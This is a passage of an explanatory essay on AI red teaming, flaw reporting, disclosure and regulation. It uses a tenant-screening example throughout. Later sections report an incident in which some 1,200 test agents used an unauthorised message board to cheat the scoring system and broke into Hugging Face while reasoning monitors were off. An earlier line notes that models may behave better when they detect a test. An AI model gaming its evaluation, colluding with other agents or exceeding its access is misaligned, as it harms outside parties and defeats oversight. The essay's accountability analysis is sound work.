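The best remedy is to draw test prompts from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers take them from a small public trial, though people may use the product differently later. Outsiders rarely see real requests, but they can ask the people affected which situations to include. A tenants' group would probably think of applicants who have lived abroad, with relatives or in a shelter. Reporting a separate rate for each situation also helps, because a reader who later learns how common each one is can work out the overall rate. Even well-chosen prompts may give misleading results if a model detects the test and behaves better than usual.

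### Why an attack success rate isn't a rate of harm

*Comparison requires valid measurement* explains that an attack success rate is usually the share of goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that work, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. One study reported 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 tries at each goal and needed only one success, while the older method was judged on a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

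The researchers also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to a version of Llama 2 and collected 50 replies to each at a very random setting. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. This many-tries figure is a fair guide to what a patient attacker could do, but it greatly overstates the risk when someone asks only once.

Neither version includes how often people make such requests. Suppose two image tools each get a million requests a day:

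- The first complies with 40% of abusive requests but receives only 10 of them, so it makes 4 abusive pictures.
- The second complies with just 2% but receives 10,000, so it makes 200.

The first tool has a much higher attack success rate than the second but causes one fiftieth of the harm. Product design also affects the number of requests, as X found after it put an "Edit Image" button beside strangers' photographs.

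Some of the supposed attacks aren't harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a set of 160 "harmful" prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade.

The choice of judge can also change the result. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same replies from two models. Of 520 replies from Llama 3, one judge classed 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%. Llama 2 looked weaker than Llama 3 under the first judge and stronger under the second, while a human reader found little difference between the two models. The lower-scoring judge missed many fake news stories and reviews, and the higher-scoring one flagged refusals as successful attacks because they mentioned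 bombs.

Some of the judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a failure by the model, even an obvious joke in response to a request for fake news. Others look for text that could hurt someone. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The human reader, one of the researchers, is also an imperfect standard, because she could tell whether code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

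Judging errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and an automated judge catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 replies, it flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so the measured rate of harm is about eleven times the true rate. Somebody has to read the flagged replies before the tester reports a number. Wan and colleagues also recommend stating what counts as harm, checking the judge against a small sample labelled by people, and trying more than one judge when comparing models.

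### A standard flaw report

Even a tester with good evidence may not know where to send it. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a reporting system with four parts: a standard report, rules for good-faith testing, bounties for more than security bugs, and a centre that passes reports to every developer affected. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

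The standard report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy the system broke. Tags help the recipient decide what to deal with first. For bad outputs, the tester should also say how often they appear. A report on TenantBrief might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | TenantBrief 2.3, website version, paid landlord account. It runs on another company's language model |
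| Date and place | November 3–5, 2026, Ohio |
| What happens | The summary says the applicant has an eviction, but no document in the file mentions one |
| Has it already harmed someone? | Probably. One applicant says she lost a flat over a false eviction. The landlord hasn't confirmed it |
| Could someone exploit it deliberately? | Possibly, but it happens in ordinary use |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new session, upload the attached invented application (18-month gap in addresses) and type "Summarise this applicant's rental history" |
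| How often | 11 of 200 applications with a gap (probably 3–10%); 0 of 300 without one (probably under 1%). One run each |
| How testers judged it | Two people compared every summary with the file |
| Who suffers | Applicants, who don't use the tool or see the summary. People who have lived abroad or in shelters may face a higher risk |
| Severity | High. An applicant can lose a home and has no way to correct the error |
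| Policy broken | The company's promise that summaries use only the uploaded documents |
| Who else should know | The language model's developer, and other companies that screen tenants with it |
| Possible remedy | Link every eviction to a page in the file, and show applicants the summary |
| Publication | Warning to tenants' groups now; full report in 14 days |

The two sample sizes make it hard to call the complaint a fluke, and they tell the engineers where to look.

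Several organisations already had reporting forms, but these differed widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Most had no separate field for the version of the product or for how the tester accessed it. Engineers need both details to find the fault.

The researchers built their own open-source form, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields, and reporters can fill in up to 30. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form refers anyone who answers yes to the last question to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

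### Rules for testers and wider bounties

Under the second part of the 2025 proposal, outside evaluators would follow a checklist for careful testing. In return, developers would publish their rules and offer a safe harbor to anyone who follows them. Longpre and Appel also want developers to replace the usual email address for reporting flaws with a system that lets anonymous testers answer questions while engineers reproduce the flaw. A few companies offer some kind of safe harbor, but there is no common set of rules.

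A bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. The proposal would extend bounties from security holes to flaws in safety and trustworthiness. Early experiments with bias bounties included one from Twitter for finding unfairness in how it cropped photographs.

OpenAI has gone some way towards this. It announced in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would pay for reports of some flaws that don't count as security holes. The main categories are hijacked AI agents, leaks of the company's own secrets, and ways around its account controls. Ordinary jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's refusals, don't qualify. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws, case by case, if the flaws create "direct paths to user harm" and have a specific remedy.

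A ChatGPT summary that falsely reports an eviction would fit that last category badly, since the rental applicant isn't the user and the remedy may not be obvious. For hijacked agents, OpenAI also requires the attack to work at least half the time. That threshold is reasonable for an attack, but it would exclude an error that occurs 5.5% of the time and affects thousands of renters.

OpenAI's rewards for testers suggest where its priorities lie. Its safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI announced that its private programme for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards pays up to $50,000, double the earlier amount. The maximum for exceptional security flaws is nearly $172,000, Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. Higher rewards for biology and security are easy to defend, because one flaw there could do enormous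 damage. But nobody has set a reward for finding harm to people outside the product, so freelance testers who need the income have less reason to look for it.

Wider bounties would also attract more low-quality reports. In July 2026 GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Any open reporting system will need paid reviewers to sort the good reports from the bad.

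### A centre that passes reports on

A flaw in one model often exists in others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a tester could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations. Under the 2025 proposal, a Disclosure Coordination Center would receive one report and send it to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including companies that host the model or build products on it. Majumdar and colleagues describe how reports could be sorted by tag. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to every report tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

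Parts of this existed by late 2026. FLARE-AI can prepare one report for many recipients, but when it launched in July it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled software flaws that affect several companies. Its experts review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected, according to *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give a flaw an official number so that everyone refers to it the same way.

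CERT is the nearest thing to the proposed centre, but it specialises in security vulnerabilities. TenantBrief's false evictions might fit better in the AI Incident Database or the AI Vulnerability Database, which accept a wider range of problems. Those are public records, though, and their operators don't have CERT's experience of getting rival companies to fix a problem together. FLARE-AI's developers worked with many of the organisations that would receive its reports, which should help with adoption, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

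### Where the comparison with software breaks down

CERT uses coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed time. For example, someone who finds a security hole in a web browser writes privately to its maker, who confirms it, writes a patch and sends it to users. The finder then publishes the details. If the maker does nothing, the finder can publish once the deadline passes, which gives the maker a reason to act quickly.

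Some disclosure deadlines for ordinary software are getting shorter. From January 2027 Anthropic will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that its models find in other people's software, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. OpenAI's plan for such flaws lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. A programmer can usually find and replace the faulty code in ordinary software.

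An AI model often has no faulty line of code to replace. Its developer can retrain it or add a filter, but either may only make the failure rarer, and may also make the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose TenantBrief's developer announces a fix, and the tester runs 200 new applications with gaps and finds no false evictions. The true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. That would be much better than 5.5%, but the developer and the tester could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw is gone.

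Deciding when to publish a flaw is harder when several developers' models share it. If the tester warns only one developer, the others stay exposed, but warning a dozen makes a leak more likely, and the slowest may delay publication. A patch also can't reach every downloaded copy of an open model.

People may disagree about whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers gave participants a description of the model's intended use, and an independent panel settled disputes over their reports. This is better than leaving the decision to the developer, but a company could avoid many complaints by describing its product's purpose narrowly.

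Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, Transluce generally gives developers up to 60 days' notice of security flaws that have a feasible fix. For behaviour such as manipulation or bad mental health advice, it decides case by case whether to give any notice, depending on whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Transluce may also give no warning to developers with a record of retaliating against researchers. Agreements that give Transluce special access can override these rules, because they may include non-disclosure terms.

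### Whether to publish

Publication pressures a developer that would rather wait. Other testers can learn from the method, and customers can choose a safer product. People who never chose the product can sometimes protect themselves too. For example, a renter who has read about TenantBrief can ask the landlord what the summary said.

The strongest reason for secrecy is that publishing a working attack helps attackers, especially if it works on many models and nobody can patch them all. Publishing the exact test prompts can also spoil the test, because a developer may train the model to pass those prompts without fixing the underlying problem. Transluce may keep some of its prompts private for this reason.

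Publicity could also tempt developers to test only questions their models already answer well, or not to test at all. Kaur's comparison with medicine suggests a remedy. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators came to expect drug companies to register a trial's design in advance and make the trial large enough to detect the harm. Before seeing any results, AI developers could likewise publish what they will test, how many tries they will make and what will count as failure. An outside evaluator would still need to check that the questions were hard enough.

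A tester can report the failure rate, the sample size and who is at risk while keeping a dangerous prompt private. If a prompt gets weapons instructions out of several models, she should probably share the wording only with people who can act on the finding. But details of TenantBrief's false evictions would help an attacker very little, and another applicant may lose a home each week she waits to publish. If she gives the company two weeks' notice, it has time to correct any mistakes in the report, and she can warn renters in the meantime.

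## Getting someone to act on the findings

Suppose the company behind TenantBrief reads the tester's report and changes nothing. She can publish her findings, and renters can then ask landlords what the summaries said. Housing or consumer law may help an applicant who lost a home. But the tester can't make the company repair the tool, and no American law on AI testing requires it even to reply to her.

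Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told contract testers what had changed because of their work. One practitioner called red teaming without such feedback "kind of a waste of time". Contractors also often chose not to tell the company about a safety problem, because they worried that speaking publicly about it later would break their confidentiality agreements.

Companies have practical reasons for acting slowly. One bad reply is rarely enough to act on, so staff look for similar ones, name the pattern and measure it. Measuring one harm first delays work on the others. An auditor told Singh and colleagues that red-team findings might justify adjusting a model but not retraining it from scratch, which costs millions. A researcher who trains models said she could change a model's data but couldn't see how customers later used the model. She thought the people with the power to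 reduce harm worked much closer to the product's users than the people who knew how to reduce it. Still, a developer that has decided not to fix a flaw could tell the tester so in a paragraph.

### What accountability would need

Four things have to be in place before a finding reliably leads to a repair:

1. A duty to test. The developer must look for specified harms at specified times, including after a major change to the product.
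2. A duty to respond. By a fixed date, the developer must repair the flaw or explain in writing why it won't.
3. Someone able to check. A person or body outside the company needs enough access and skill to judge whether the test was any good and whether the repair worked.
4. A consequence. Ignoring these duties has to cost the developer more than meeting them.

The need to check that a fix works is easy to overlook. If TenantBrief's developer closes the tester's account before announcing a fix, the public has only the announcement as evidence that the problem is gone.

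Governments have tried several combinations of the four:

| Rules | Duty to test | Duty to respond | Who can check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Developers of the largest models reported their red-team results | They described what they had done to make the model safer | The federal government | For failing to report, not for a bad result |
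| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | Reduce the risks and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, which can test a model itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks | Follow the plan, and report critical incidents within 15 days | The attorney general and the state's emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation |
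| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | The attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| US voluntary framework (August 2026) | None | None made public | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None for refusing |

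The 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report red-teaming results to the government, which did not have to publish them. The order defined red teaming broadly, but the reporting rule applied only to models that might seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order's testing and reporting requirements ended when it was revoked, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes.

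### What Europe requires

Only the EU has all four parts, at least on paper. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have had this duty since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for neglecting it until August 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will enforce it. The maximum fine is large enough to matter, since a company with €10 billion in annual revenue could pay €300 million.

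The act lets developers do the testing themselves. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is similar to one already judged safe or unless they can't find anyone qualified. They send the AI Office a full report on each model. They publish a summary only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk.

The code concentrates on four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, so a regulator could try to apply it to discrimination on a very large scale. The act deals with hiring software separately, under its rules for high-risk uses. Those rules will require developers to test the software but not to use outside testers.

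### What the states require

The laws in California and New York focus on large-scale disasters. In California, a large developer must publish a plan for assessing such risks, follow it, and report the results when it releases a model. It must also disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. The reports may have gaps because developers can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security.

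The developer writes the plan that it must then obey, which gives it a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, describes what may be an example. OpenAI had already committed to working with outsiders on tests in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower document to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. There, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain input", and it largely left out models that it uses internally. The older policy still applies, but only breaking the newer one exposes OpenAI to penalties in California, so a cautious lawyer would probably have advised the weaker wording.

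The penalties are also small compared with the cost of serious repairs. In the earlier example, a developer saved $2 million by not fixing a flaw. Even a guaranteed $1 million fine would have left it $1 million better off.

None of these five sets of rules would clearly have required xAI to test what Grok did with strangers' photographs, or TenantBrief's developer to check for invented evictions.

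### The American framework that nobody can read

The present US programme began with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It told federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary scheme around it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to fall under the scheme. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Developers may choose to give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* rules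 out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing system.

On August 3 a White House official said the government's voluntary AI safety tests were final but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By September 10 the White House had still not released the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration later declined to hand over key documents anyway (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

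Some of this secrecy is sensible, for the same reasons testers keep dangerous prompts private. But the public could learn which companies take part and what happens after a bad result without seeing any test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't have to accept consequential AI outputs on "institutional faith" rather than evidence others can verify.

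A government evaluator can be independent of developers and still depend on politicians who want the industry to grow. As of November, officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone altered a result, but it makes the centre's independence harder to trust, particularly when outsiders can't see the rules it works under.

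### What Britain's institute tests and publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, publishes more. Developers give it early access to models by agreement. It tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, whether they can work without supervision, and how easily testers can defeat their safeguards. It also studies effects on people, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

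The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. Its testers broke the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time this took rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This suggests developers can improve their safeguards when they try. The institute didn't name the models, so a customer couldn't use the result to choose between products. It does sometimes name them, as in 2024, when it and its American counterpart published the results of their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

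The AI Security Institute has expertise and early access, but it can't order a developer to fix anything. Its remit is also limited, as ministers said when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain's planned scheme for authorised testers will cover sexual imagery, but nobody has a similar job testing tools that misjudge tenants.

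### The break-in at Hugging Face

Testing can hurt outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when about 700 of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets during the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers'. Both statements appear in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

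This was an externality, a harm to third parties. OpenAI decided how to run the test and stood to learn from it, while Hugging Face and its customers bore part of the risk without knowing about the test.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. Not For Private Gain sets out the sequence, drawing largely on what the company and its employees have disclosed:

- In May, a team noticed that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but didn't recognise the significance.
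- On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7.
- The break-in followed. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

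The timeline comes from a critic, and warnings are easier to recognise afterwards. Staff at a company that runs thousands of agents must see a lot of odd behaviour that leads nowhere. But the sequence shows that a developer can fail to act on a finding even when its own employees make it. A better red team would not have helped much, because people had already noticed the problem. OpenAI needed a rule that an unexplained escape stops the test until somebody senior has reviewed it.

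### Six days of investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at the company and took no payment, according to a copy of METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They talked with staff and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' private reasoning.

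They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but Hugging Face still lost control of its data.

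The investigators could not answer the questions that mattered most to Hugging Face. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to examining how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says this scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. The transcripts came almost entirely from July 7 to 13, although agents had used such message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators neither saw OpenAI's separate report before it was published nor checked its claims.

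Greenblatt called the access an excellent precedent. It was much better than nothing, and the investigators stated its limits plainly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with a law to compel it when an incident is severe enough.

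METR has made a milder proposal, that AI companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The comparison with aviation favours the commenter, because an airline doesn't get to decide whether investigators may ask about maintenance.

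### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need OpenAI's agreement to ask about its safeguards. He announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company on September 30. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, alleging that they had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

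One allegation in the complaint bears directly on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 cases of lost control over agents in its tests, when the public had heard of only 27. Xinhua reports both figures. The gap might partly reflect different definitions of an incident, and no court has yet tested the claim. If the figures are right, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have known about at most a third of the cases.

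OpenAI replied that California's suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general, Rob Bonta. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports Bonta's view that the full risk is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

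OpenAI is right that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also got into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. But this is a better reason to sue Anthropic and Meta as well than to leave OpenAI alone.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could instead count the people misled, for example, and reach a far larger sum. Even then, the orders and the repayment would probably matter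 more.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so the law can miss smaller failures that come before a disaster. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could argue about whether it applies to the break-in.

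### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. If it suspects a company has misled people about a product, it can demand documents and testimony and bring a case.

The FTC can act on such findings without a new AI law, and its powers reach well beyond catastrophic risk. TenantBrief's developer promised that its summaries use only the documents a landlord uploads. A summary that reports a false eviction not found in those documents breaks that promise, so the tester's report could support a complaint of deception. This is one more reason to record which policy a flaw violates. But such a case depends heavily on what the company chose to promise. Regulators also usually act after the harm is done, and the FTC can pursue only a few of the many complaints it receives.

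### Would mandatory testing be worse testing?

Some people who want developers to act on findings still oppose requiring them to test or publish. They worry that publicity will tempt companies to set themselves easy tests. Singh and colleagues cite examples from older forms of red teaming, in which organisations took vulnerable machines offline before the testers arrived. OpenAI's second safety document is more recent evidence of the same temptation. Rules also become outdated quickly. A rule that named the standard tests of 2024 would now make companies pay to run tests that every model passes.

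Voluntary arrangements sometimes work. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. He reported no pushback. OpenAI also paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the company's highest danger level for hacking.

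The committee's role is not entirely voluntary, however. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they secured commitments about that role, including the committee's power to stop a release. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee's members are part-time, that there is no public sign of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company, and that all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or why.

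Under a purely voluntary system, the developer decides what to test, whether the result is bad and whether to tell anyone. That is a bigger problem than mandatory tests becoming box-ticking, because outsiders can at least read a poor mandatory test and criticise it. A voluntary scheme can also be as narrow as any mandate. The voluntary federal framework, for example, measures only hacking.

The objection is a good reason to write mandates carefully. A regulator or outside evaluator could choose some of the questions and keep them secret until the test, which would make it harder for a company to arrange an easy one. The rules could name the harms to look for but leave the method open, so that they don't become outdated. The heaviest penalties should be for concealment. If a fine depends on how many flaws a company finds, the company will look for fewer, so one that reports all 80 of its incidents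 should be in a much better legal position than one that reports only 27 of 80.
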